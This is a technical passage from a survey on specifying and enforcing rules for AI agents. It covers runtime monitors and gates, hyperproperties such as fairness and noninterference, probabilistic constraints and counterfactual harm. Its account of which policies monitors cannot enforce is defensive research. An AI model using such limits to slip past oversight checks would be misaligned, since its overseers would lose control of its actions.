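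Totals can also go out of date. In Peng and Wu's simplest case, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to transfer one more credit. Both checks use the total of 9, both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the check and the transfer were separate operations, about 80 went through. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, stops other operations from changing the relevant total between the check and the transfer, and exactly 50 went through. The rule was correct in every version, so a richer grammar would not have prevented the overspending.

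### What a monitor can enforce

A language may be able to express a rule that no monitor can enforce while the agent is running. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that monitors that watch a program and stop it if its next step would break the policy can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't predict the program's later steps, and the program may end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that a later step might repair. After a customer pays, for example, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may do nothing at all.

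Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, so they can keep running totals. He thought real policies would need only modest amounts of memory. That seems right for a daily cap, although a table of recipients grows with use.

However, not every safety property is enforceable. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but stopping the program that has the printer can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

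*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) considers monitors that can also suppress an action without stopping the program, or insert an action of their own. It requires a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that everything that takes effect obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obey it. If the program may do anything, and the monitor has to pass on each acceptable action before it looks at the next, the monitor can still enforce only safety properties, even with these extra powers.

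A monitor that can delay actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The monitor can report to the assistant that a payment has gone through while holding it back. It releases the payment and the confirmation together once the assistant sends the confirmation, so if the assistant never sends one, no payment takes place.

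In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same three researchers show that this method works for what they call *renewal properties*, subject to some conditions on computability and on the empty run. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the confirmation policy if one confirmation can cover all earlier payments.

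But suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant pays A, pays B, confirms A, pays C, confirms B, and so on forever. It eventually confirms every payment, so the run obeys the policy. Yet after the first payment, at least one is always unconfirmed, so the monitor can never safely release what it is holding.

The method also requires the monitor to imitate the result of any action it holds back. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. A payment has the same problem if the confirmation must include the bank's reference number, which doesn't exist until the payment goes through.

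### A gate for irreversible actions

Ray returns to monitors that can't delay actions. His *gate* takes as input the actions that have already taken effect, the action the agent proposes, and the values of a fixed set of predicates. It must then allow or block the proposed action before anything irreversible happens. The gate's memory is an automaton that may have registers and counters, including counters for each recipient.

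Ray's theorem states that such a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the permitted kind recognises which finite runs are still acceptable. The policy must allow at least one run.

One direction is straightforward. Given the automaton, the gate runs it alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take it into a bad state. For the other direction, consider a transparent gate that tries to enforce the confirmation policy:

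1. The assistant proposes a payment. It might confirm the payment next, and that run would obey the policy, so the gate has to allow the payment.
2. The assistant then proposes to read an email. It could still confirm the payment afterwards, so the gate has to allow this too.
3. The same is true of every further email. The gate therefore allows an endless run with a payment and no confirmation, which violates the policy.

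If a policy isn't a safety property, some run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still be continued in a way that satisfies the policy. The gate also supplies the automaton that the theorem requires. The automaton runs the gate on a finite sequence of actions and rejects the sequence at the gate's first refusal.

This argument takes "sound" to mean that an endless run as a whole obeys the policy. Ray's formal definition is weaker and requires only that, after any finite part of the run, it is still possible to continue in a way that obeys the policy. Every run meets that condition under the confirmation policy, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing the policy. The theorem needs the stronger definition, and the proof works with it.

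The limits of the automaton therefore also limit what these gates can enforce exactly. A gate with finitely many states can't enforce the refund rule without errors, but a gate with a counter that goes up and down can. If the user will accept some unnecessary refusals, a gate can enforce a stricter policy instead. For example, it could require a confirmation *before* each payment, but this would block runs where the confirmation would have come afterwards.

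The theorem also assumes that the predicates are always correct. If a rule depends on whether an email contains personal data, and a fallible model makes that classification, the guarantee holds only relative to the model's output. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does after a refusal, such as trying again in another way. Letting the gate replace a bad action with a better one can make the gate more useful, but doesn't enlarge the class of policies it can enforce.

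A gate of this kind judges one action at a time. Judging a whole program that the assistant submits for approval is harder. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about prime numbers, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Watching the program would reveal any violation, but a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to approve the program from its code alone. The paper shows that no set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. These are worst cases, and the paper's simulations suggest that ordinary programs seldom cause this difficulty.

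### Whether a rule can ever block anything

Before installing a learned rule, someone might want to check that it can block something. For example, the rule "block a transfer if today's total is above 1,000 pounds and below 500" can never block anything. Ray calls a policy *nontrivial* if it rules out at least one finite run. He proves that no algorithm can decide whether a policy is nontrivial for every policy whose automaton has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero.

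The proof relies on the fact that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. Any program for that machine can be turned into a policy that executes one instruction each time the agent performs an action called "tick" and forbids the tick on which the program would halt. A second action, "safe", switches the policy off permanently, so some runs always obey it. The policy forbids something exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

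The policy is still easy to enforce, because the gate only has to carry out one instruction per tick. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every policy in this language, but people can still analyse particular policies. For example, the refund rule clearly forbids a refund before the first purchase.

Ray also describes a restricted class for which such a checker does exist. A policy in this class consists of separate parts, and the gate blocks an action if any part forbids it. A part may use registers that test for equality, a table with counters for each recipient or other key, or a fixed list of overall counters. The counters can only go up. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant, but not with another counter.

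Two simplifications make these policies possible to check:

- **Large totals are all alike.** If the only limit on a counter is 1,000, the checker can treat every total above 1,000 as the same. That leaves 1,002 cases.
- **One recipient is enough.** The recipients' entries don't affect one another. If some run breaks the limit for one recipient, the actions that involve only that recipient break it too. The checker therefore needs to consider only one, however many the assistant pays.

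Policies in this class can set a cap for each recipient, set daily quotas using a trusted clock, require a login before access, and ban sending anything after the user revokes access. Deciding whether such a policy is nontrivial is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the policy's length. The time may still grow exponentially, since a cap of a million takes only seven digits to write but creates about a million cases.

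The original refund rule is outside the class because two counters that only go up, one for purchases and one for refunds, can act as a single counter that goes up and down if a rule is allowed to compare them. The version that checks each order number is in the class.

The class also excludes a per-recipient cap that falls from 1,000 to 100 pounds when the user reports her card stolen, because each recipient's entry would have to respond to an event that concerns all recipients. To keep the policy within what the checker can handle, a designer could leave the caps unchanged and add a separate rule that forbids all transfers after the report.

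## Comparing runs, and harms that no single run shows

Rules that use counters, registers or operators for time apply to only one run at a time. Suppose the assistant handles returns for the user's online shop, with a separate run for each customer. Two customers return the same model of kettle after 40 days, in the same condition. The shop owes no refund that late but may give one as a favour. The assistant refunds one customer and refuses the other, though they differ only in their names. Either decision would have been fine if both customers had received it, so the harm is the difference in treatment between the two runs.

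No rule about single runs can express this harm. Such a rule classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable. Under Clarkson and Schneider's definition, a system satisfies the rule exactly when every run it can produce is acceptable. Let *g* be a run that ends in a refund for the kettle and *r* a run that ends in a refusal.

1. A shop that refunds everyone in this position does nothing wrong, so the rule has to accept *g*.
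2. A shop that refuses everyone in this position does nothing wrong either, so the rule has to accept *r*.
3. A shop that produces both *g* and *r* then has only acceptable runs, so the rule accepts the shop that discriminates.

Adding more rules about single runs doesn't help, because several such rules are equivalent to one that joins them with "and".

This proof uses three behaviours because no two of them are indistinguishable. The rule "always refund" separates the discriminating shop from the generous one, and "never refund" separates it from the strict one, but no single rule gives the right verdict on all three.

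The result also depends on what counts as a run. If one run covers everything the assistant does for the shop in a year, it contains both decisions, and a rule can use a table of past claims to compare them. However, the table contains only claims that customers have made. If nobody with a foreign name has returned a kettle, the table can't show how the assistant would treat such a customer.

A stricter rule about single runs can still prevent the harm. "Refund a return if it arrives within 30 days, and otherwise refuse" leaves the assistant no choice, so identical claims get identical answers. But the shop can then no longer make exceptions for late returns.

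### Leaks

Information leaks can have the same structure. Suppose a supplier asks when the user will pay an invoice. The assistant replies "on Friday" if the user's account is in credit and "next week" if it is overdrawn. Neither reply mentions the account, but a supplier who knows how the assistant works can tell from the reply whether the account is overdrawn.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues give a minimal example in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014). A program sets a public variable to 1 if a secret number is 0, and to 0 otherwise. The program never copies the secret, so a filter that searches its output for the secret finds nothing. But anyone who reads the public variable learns whether the secret is 0.

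In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *noninterference*, a property of systems that do not leak secrets. A system has this property if commands from users with access to secrets do not affect what other users observe. For the assistant, this means that changing only the account balance never affects anything the supplier can see.

Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. A requirement on single runs is the set of acceptable runs. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all runs the system can produce is one of those sets. Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty that no requirement on single runs could express.

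Removing some of a system's possible runs can't break a requirement on single runs, but it can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. If we remove the first two options, the program always outputs the secret.

A monitor that blocks actions also removes runs, so it can create a leak. Suppose the assistant answers "Friday" or "next week" at random, and the user adds a rule that blocks promises of payment on Friday when the account is overdrawn. A supplier who reads "Friday" now knows that the account is not overdrawn.

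A rule about single runs can prevent some leaks by being too strict. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system may not write to the network after it has read a file. The user could forbid emails to suppliers after the assistant has checked the balance, but this would also block every harmless email to a supplier from then on.

### HyperLTL

HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced, adds variables for runs to linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula starts with quantifiers, where ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "there is a run π". Then comes an ordinary LTL formula with each predicate labeled by a run, so refund[π] means that the assistant gives a refund in run π. The operators for time move through all the runs in step. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) points out that putting one ∀ in front of any LTL formula turns it into a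 HyperLTL formula.

The rule against leaking the balance follows a formula for noninterference in *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019):

∀π ∀π′ (always (inputs[π] = inputs[π′]) → always (visible[π] = visible[π′]))

"Inputs" is the group of predicates for everything the assistant receives except the balance, and "visible" is the group for everything the supplier can see. The equals sign means that every predicate in the group has the same value in both runs at the current step, and → means "if ... then". The whole formula means that if two runs have the same inputs throughout, apart from the balance, the supplier sees the same thing in both.

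This rule does not apply to two runs if their inputs differ at any point, even long after the replies have revealed the balance. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2020) uses a formula that avoids this gap by requiring the outputs to match for as long as the inputs do.

The rule for equal treatment is

∀π ∀π′ (claim[π] = claim[π′] → (eventually refund[π] ↔ eventually refund[π′]))

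where ↔ means "if and only if". "Claim" is the group of facts that the shop may take into account, such as the item, its price, its condition and the days since delivery. With no "always" in front, the comparison of claims applies to the first step, when the claim arrives. The second half uses "eventually" because one customer may get a refund after three messages and another after five, and a step-by-step comparison would treat this as a difference.

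The customer's name isn't part of the claim, so it must not affect the result. Whoever writes the rule has to decide what else to leave out. If the claim includes the postcode, the rule lets the assistant refuse refunds to people from poor districts. If it leaves out the kettle's condition, an assistant that has refunded an intact kettle must also refund a smashed one.

Some systems have to reveal part of a secret, as a password checker does when it reports whether a password was correct. Clarkson and colleagues allow for this by comparing only runs that agree on the part that is revealed. They also show how to limit the size of a leak. For a deterministic program whose possible secrets are equally likely, a limit of *n* bits means that no set of 2^*n* + 1 runs has the same public inputs but a different public output for each run. The formula has one variable for each of these runs, so a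 limit of 10 bits requires 1,025 variables and 524,800 comparisons between pairs.

The number of variables in a formula affects which harms it can express. Under a limit of one bit, a system may give any two of the replies A, B and C to the same public input, but not all three. A formula that starts with ∀π ∀π′ and has no other quantifiers can't express this limit. It has to accept the systems with replies A and B, B and C, and A and C. Every pair of runs in the system with all three replies occurs in one of those, so the formula accepts that system too. This is the same argument as the one about the two shops, with pairs of runs in place of single runs.

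### Two copies side by side

A tool that can check only ordinary LTL can still check the rule for equal treatment, by a method called *self-composition*:

1. Make two copies of the system, and rename the predicates so that the first copy has "refund 1" and the second has "refund 2".
2. Run the copies in step. Each state of the combined system is a pair of states, and each of its runs is a pair of runs.
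3. Drop the quantifiers from the HyperLTL formula and use the renamed predicates. The result, "if claim 1 equals claim 2, then eventually refund 1 if and only if eventually refund 2", is an LTL formula about one run of the combined system.

Every pair of original runs occurs as a combined run, so the combined system satisfies the LTL formula exactly when the original system satisfies the HyperLTL formula. Two copies of a system with 1,000 states have a million combined states, and three copies have a billion. Even so, Coenen and colleagues note that checking formulas with only ∀ quantifiers is in the same complexity class as checking LTL.

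Nobody can list the states of an assistant built on a language model, but people can still run it twice. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, mentions secure multi-execution, a security technique that runs a system several times with different secret inputs. The shop could likewise submit one claim under two names and compare the results. Different results would show a violation, but matching results would not rule out violations on other claims.

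A monitor can also compare real runs as they arrive. The basic algorithm that Finkbeiner describes stores every run and tracks every combination of runs. For a rule about pairs of runs, it would track almost 50 million pairs after 10,000 customers. Practical tools reduce this work by merging runs that begin the same way and by using symmetry. If a refusal would conflict with an earlier refund, the monitor could block the refusal, but then the first decision on each kind of claim, right or wrong, would bind all the later ones.

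### When the assistant acts at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the assistant begins some emails with "Hello" and others with "Hi", two runs with the same inputs can look different to the supplier. The runs then violate the formula against leaks, even though the supplier learns nothing about the balance from the greeting.

*Generalized noninterference* allows such variation:

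∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ always (secret[π″] = secret[π] and visible[π″] = visible[π′])

"Visible" now covers both sides of the exchange with the supplier. For any two runs, there must be a third with the secret of the first and the visible exchange of the second, so anything the supplier might see must be possible at any balance. The assistant that promises payment on Friday only when the account is in credit breaks this rule, because no run combines an overdrawn account with that promise.

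Plain self-composition doesn't work for this formula. Three copies of the system produce every combination of three runs, and an LTL rule has to hold for all of them. Generalized noninterference needs only one suitable third run for each pair, and most third runs won't be. Koleini and colleagues concluded that self-composition does not seem able to express such policies.

A checker has to determine whether some pair of runs has no suitable third run. Before Coenen and colleagues' paper, the only known algorithm did this by constructing the complement of the system's behaviour, which they describe as "completely impractical for realistic systems". Each further switch between ∀ and ∃ adds another exponential to the computational complexity.

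They instead treat the problem as a game. One player builds the first two runs a step at a time, and the other responds to each move by adding a step to the third. If the second player has a strategy that always works, the system satisfies the formula. But the second player may lack such a strategy even when the system satisfies the formula, because the right move can depend on what the first player does later. The user can then add *prophecy variables*, which tell the second player something about the first player's future steps.

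Watching the assistant can never prove that it violates generalized noninterference, because the missing third run may not have happened yet. The formula also doesn't account for how often things happen. An assistant would satisfy it by promising payment on Friday in 999 of 1,000 runs when the account is in credit and in one of 1,000 runs when it is overdrawn. Excluding such an assistant would require a rule about probabilities.

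### Averages over runs

Clarkson and Schneider distinguish the policy "the mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" from a policy that sets the same limit on the mean over all executions. The second policy is a hyperproperty. Suppose nine runs each have a response time of 0.5 seconds and a tenth takes 4 seconds. The tenth run breaks the first policy, but the system meets the second because the overall mean is 0.85 seconds.

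Their formula for the second policy takes the mean of a *set* of response times. This gives the wrong answer here if read literally, because a set contains each value only once, so the formula averages just 0.5 and 4 and gives 2.25. Refunds raise the same problem. A shop that refuses one in a thousand identical claims has the same set of runs as a shop that refuses half of them. To tell the shops apart, each run has to include a unique value, such as an order number, or the description of the system has to include probabilities.

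A HyperLTL formula with only ∀ quantifiers can't express the limit on the overall mean. If such a formula is true of a set of runs, it is also true of every subset, because a subset has fewer combinations of runs to check. However, the ten runs together meet the limit, and the slow run alone does not. This argument doesn't apply to formulas with ∃, but those still have a fixed number of variables for runs, while a mean depends on every run.

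### What else HyperLTL cannot express

Suppose the user wants every run to meet the same deadline for answering all customers, but doesn't specify the deadline. The assistant might eventually answer every customer in every run and still fail this requirement, if for every number of steps some possible run takes longer. According to Finkbeiner's overview, HyperLTL can't express this requirement, but a first-order logic with a way to refer to the same step in another run can.

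Neither logic can express "at every even step, *p* has the same value in all runs", which resembles Wolper's example for LTL. An extension called HyperQPTL can, because it adds quantifiers over predicates. It can also express what an observer knows. For example, the supplier knows that the account is overdrawn if it is overdrawn in every run that has looked the same to the supplier so far. An algorithm can still check whether a finite system satisfies a HyperQPTL formula. The next more expressive logic in Finkbeiner's hierarchy can describe the computations of a Turing machine, so no algorithm can check all of its formulas this way.

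Finkbeiner says that fairness, privacy and explainability are arguably hyperproperties in Clarkson and Schneider's sense, but that a specification language to unify them "remains out of reach for now".

### Learning rules that compare runs

*AutoSpec* learned from individually labeled records. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) likewise seeks an LTL formula that is true of a set of desirable runs and false of a set of undesirable ones. Labels of this kind can't describe the refund harm. If reviewers judge each run alone, they will mark both the refund and the refusal as acceptable. If they mark the refusal as harmful because they know about the other customer, an identical refusal from a shop that refuses everyone will get the opposite label.

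Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the first learning algorithm for hyperproperties. It learns *k-safety* hyperproperties, for which any violation can be established from the beginnings of at most *k* runs. The learner can ask a teacher whether a given set of unfinished runs already breaks the rule, or whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

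The learner doesn't know *k*, so it begins with single runs. In the paper's example, the rule is that *p* is true at the first step of every run and that *p* has the same value in any two runs at every step. From single runs, the learner finds only the first part of this rule. The teacher then presents two runs that both begin with *p* and differ at the second step, and the learner moves on to pairs of runs.

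The number of proposals is at most the number of states in the smallest correct automaton, but the learner's running time grows exponentially with *k*. With 10 predicates, a step of one run can take 1,024 forms, a step of a pair about a million, and a step of a triple about a billion. The teacher is a bigger obstacle. A program can be the teacher if someone already has the rule as a suitable kind of formula, but a shop owner can't look at an automaton over pairs of runs and find a pair it misclassifies. Finkbeiner and colleagues had not yet implemented the algorithm for HyperLTL.

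*Mining Hyperproperties using Temporal Logics* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that needs no teacher. It takes a fixed set of runs and a grammar from the user, and looks for a formula that is true of the set. It was the first program to do this for formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ without using a template. *Specification Mining for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nesterini, 2025) explains the search in detail. The search starts with a random formula from the grammar and repeatedly changes its quantifiers or another part of it. It always keeps a change that improves the formula's score, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. It ends when it finds a formula that is true of the set, or fails after 500 rounds.

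The score is the number of combinations of runs whose results would have to change before the result of the whole formula changed. For example, if the formula requires each of four runs to have a suitable partner, and each has two, the score is 2. With three variables and 100 runs, computing the score may take 970,200 checks, although Nesterini gives a faster test that stops once the answer is certain. The user chooses the number of variables before the search begins, so a program restricted to two variables can't find the one-bit limit on leaks.

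The program also assumes that the runs it receives are acceptable together. If they come from a shop that discriminates, they violate the rule for equal treatment, and the program will reject that rule in favour of ones the shop already obeys. The program will also reject generalized noninterference, even if the system obeys it, when the sample lacks the third run for some pair.

A learner could instead use labelled pairs of runs. As in self-composition, it could combine the two runs of each pair into one run with twice as many predicates, then look for an LTL formula that is true of the acceptable pairs and false of the harmful ones. Each pair should appear in both orders, since it doesn't matter which customer comes first. Reviewers would have to judge pairs directly, because labels on 1,000 single runs don't determine the labels of the 499,500 pairs they form.

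Most of those pairs would be uninformative anyway, because two customers seldom make exactly the same claim. The shop could create better pairs by replaying a claim under a different name, or by replaying an exchange with a supplier with a different balance. For generalized noninterference, reviewers would have to judge all the runs a system can produce, or a sample large enough to contain the third runs. For a limit on average response time, each example is a whole log, so a month's log of 10,000 runs gives the learner only one labelled example.

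## Probability, causation, belief and duty

A rule that compares runs can require something to be possible or impossible, but not to be rare. Suppose one company's delivery cars crash on one trip in ten million, and another's crash on one trip in a thousand. Both fleets have the same set of possible runs, so "never crash" rejects both and a rule that permits crashes accepts both.

The rule "crash with probability below one in a million" accepts the first fleet and rejects the second, but applying it requires a probability for each kind of run. Harms that involve causation, belief or duty also depend on something a record of events leaves out.

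### Rare crashes

Probabilistic temporal logics have an operator for risk. If φ is a formula about one run, P<p [φ] is true of a system when the runs that satisfy φ have a total probability below p. The limit on crashes becomes

P<0.000001 [eventually crash].

The operator can also set a minimum probability. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), for example, an agent has a duty to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7.

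The probability of a crash depends on how long a run lasts. If a run is one trip, a fleet that makes a million trips a day can stay just within the limit and still crash almost once a day on average. If a run goes on forever and every trip carries the same small risk, a crash is certain eventually, so the formula rejects both fleets. The designer has to choose whether a run is a trip, a year or the lifetime of a car, and this choice changes which fleets the formula accepts.

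A monitor can't detect a violation of this rule from a single event, as it can with an unapproved transfer, because one crash doesn't prove that the probability of a crash is too high. A long safe record is also weak evidence that the probability is low enough, since even a fleet with no crashes would need about three million trips to show at the 95% confidence level that it meets the limit. A company could instead calculate the probability from a model of its cars and roads, but the result would be only as accurate as the model.

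### A budget for the average run

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, researchers often limit risk with a budget. They describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost for each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

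E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + ...] ≤ β.

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps, E is the average over the policy's runs, β is the budget, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less.

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) call a budget of this kind a *soft constraint*. Their example is a limit of 3 units of energy. Like the limit on mean response time, this limit can be met even when some runs exceed it.

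Two assistants can have the same average loss but very different worst runs. Suppose one loses 3 pounds through mistaken payments in every run. The other loses nothing in 999,999 runs out of a million and 3 million pounds in the remaining one. Ignoring the discount, both lose 3 pounds on average, so a budget for average pounds lost allows both or neither. If costs are never negative, an average of 3 pounds guarantees that at most 3 runs in 1,000 lose 1,000 pounds or more. But a user who can't afford to lose 1,000 pounds may want a much smaller risk.

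The designer can define a second cost, equal to 1 if a run's losses pass 1,000 pounds and 0 otherwise. The average of this cost is the probability of a large loss, so a budget of 0.000001 limits that probability to one in a million. Since the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action, the state has to include the running total of losses. The new cost is the same for a loss of 1,001 pounds as for a loss of 3 million, so the designer would need further thresholds to separate them.

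Gaurav and colleagues learn the cost function from expert demonstrations, given the reward and the budget. Their method finds the best policy within the budget, then raises the cost of what that policy does while keeping the experts' average cost within the budget, and repeats. Because only the average has to stay within the budget, the method can learn a constraint that experts occasionally violate, whereas a learner that required every demonstration to comply would have to drop it. This also suits environments involving chance, where an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. However, the learned cost function is a neural network, so people can't read it as a rule.

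### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating objectives in reinforcement learning. They treat an objective as a ranking of policies, so one formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms.

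Five of the formalisms can each produce a ranking that none of the other four can:

| Formalism | How it ranks policies | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a formula is true | Three policies in strict order, when each policy has only one possible run |
| Reward machines | By discounted rewards that can depend on the state of an automaton | "Never enter the bad state", with every nonzero risk per step equally bad |
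| Limit average rewards | By the average reward per step in the long run | A preference between policies that differ only in their first few steps |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | By discounted rewards, adjusted for how the policy spreads its choices over actions | A preference for different actions in two states over the same action in both |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | By a function applied to the expected discounted reward | A preference for policies that sometimes take each of three actions, with all such policies equally good |

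The first row means that a single formula can't express degrees of harm. It is either true or false of a run, so it can't rank a death as worse than an injury and an injury as worse than a scratch, though a set of several formulas could.

In the separating example closest to the crash rule, an agent makes a single choice, A or B, which fixes the rest of the run. The objective is to choose A with a probability of at least one half. All policies that do so are equally good, and better than any that don't. Outer nonlinear Markov rewards can express this objective by giving A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, taking the average, and checking whether it is at least one half.

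Now suppose a designer may give each complete run any score at all, and ranks policies by their average score. This is a very flexible formalism, but it can't express the objective:

1. There are only two runs, with scores *f*(A) and *f*(B).
2. Always choosing A must rank above always choosing B, so *f*(A) must be greater than *f*(B).
3. Always choosing A must rank equal to tossing a fair coin, so *f*(A) = ½*f*(A) + ½*f*(B).
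4. Step 3 gives *f*(A) = *f*(B), which contradicts step 2.

The same argument applies to the cars. If a fleet that never crashes and a fleet that crashes once in ten million trips are equally acceptable, a safe trip and a crash must have the same score. A fleet that crashes on every trip would then be acceptable too. The probabilistic operator and the cost budget avoid this problem by applying the threshold after taking the average.

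The objective violates the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice under risk, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the axioms or with such objectives. The objective may also seem unreasonable because a company that saw no difference between no crashes and one crash in every two million trips would pay nothing to prevent the crashes. One reply to the objection is that a prohibition only has to separate permitted policies from forbidden ones, and a reward can still favour the safer of two permitted policies.

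The comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, and it doesn't measure how hard each formalism is to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can handle the most expressive formalisms in general.

Even a ranking that uses the probability of every run misses some differences between policies. Suppose two assistants never come across the user's bank password and behave identically in every state they reach, but one would empty her account if it found the password. Both have the same distribution over runs, so any ranking based only on that distribution must treat them as equal.

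### Two treatments with equal results

What would have happened also matters for deciding whether an action caused harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If the drugs work equally often on patients who would have recovered anyway and on those who would not, the results for 100 patients are:

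| | 50 who would have lived untreated | 50 who would have died untreated | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 80 |

Both treatments have the same survival rate, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparison with a *default action*, here giving no treatment. For a patient who has received a treatment, the harm is the expected value of

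max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

The expression for benefit is the one for harm with the two utilities swapped. If survival has utility 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment and would have lived without it. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so both treatments have a net benefit of 0.3. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. To make the agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility.

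One example is an assistant that manages an investment for a user, Alice, who expects to make 100 dollars, give or take 100. The assistant can multiply her investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds 10 dollars for certain, or cancel the investment and return her 80 dollars. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of 100 dollars into a loss of 2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, although it can only help her, and may cancel the investment to avoid market swings it didn't cause. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

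A more practical example uses trial data on the drug aripiprazole. According to Richens and colleagues' model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% but average symptom improvement by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

### What a trial cannot reveal

No trial can measure the 10% harm of treatment 2 directly, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 80% of treated patients survive and 50% of untreated ones. Two explanations fit these results:

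- The drug kills 20 patients in every 100, all of whom would have died anyway. The harm is 0.
- The drug kills 20 patients in every 100, all of whom would have lived. The harm is 0.2.

No rule about trial results can distinguish the two explanations, however large the trial. The same range applies to treatment 1. Its harm is zero only because the example stipulates that the drug never kills anyone, which the survival rates don't show.

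The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: what occurs together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened otherwise. A trial answers questions at the second level, while harm as Richens and colleagues define it belongs to the third. The *causal hierarchy theorem*, due to Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, states that for almost all causal models, the answers at a lower level don't determine all the answers at a higher one. Some higher-level answers may still follow; for example, if every treated patient survives, we know the treatment killed nobody.

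Calculating harm therefore requires a *structural causal model*. This model has an equation for each variable that computes its value from its causes and from hidden factors, such as the patient's constitution. To work out what would have happened to a patient with a different treatment, one infers what one can about her hidden factors from what did happen, changes the treatment in the model, and recomputes the outcome. Richens and colleagues point out that one can still calculate an upper bound on the harm without a full model.

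The rule "do not use treatment 2" would avoid all this, but someone would have to know which treatment is harmful, and the rule could become wrong if the disease or the drug changed. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. For every objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, there is some change in how actions affect outcomes after which an agent that maximises the objective may choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. This holds even if people have adjusted the objective to penalise harmful treatments. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

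The theorem assumes that there are at least two alternatives to the default action and that the user cares about outcomes as well as actions. It shows that a damaging change exists, but not that such changes are common. A designer who notices one could revise the objective.

### Disputes about the definition of harm

Of the 20 patients killed by treatment 2, Richens and colleagues' basic definition counts as harmed only the 10 who would otherwise have lived. But the treatment may have harmed the other 10 too. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him.

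They propose that an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for her than a *default utility*.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, one changes the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball didn't kill him. If one keeps fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. By the same reasoning, treatment 2 harmed all 20 patients if the default is survival. Richens and colleagues' more general definition can also handle such cases by following effects along selected causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it doesn't explain how to select the paths.

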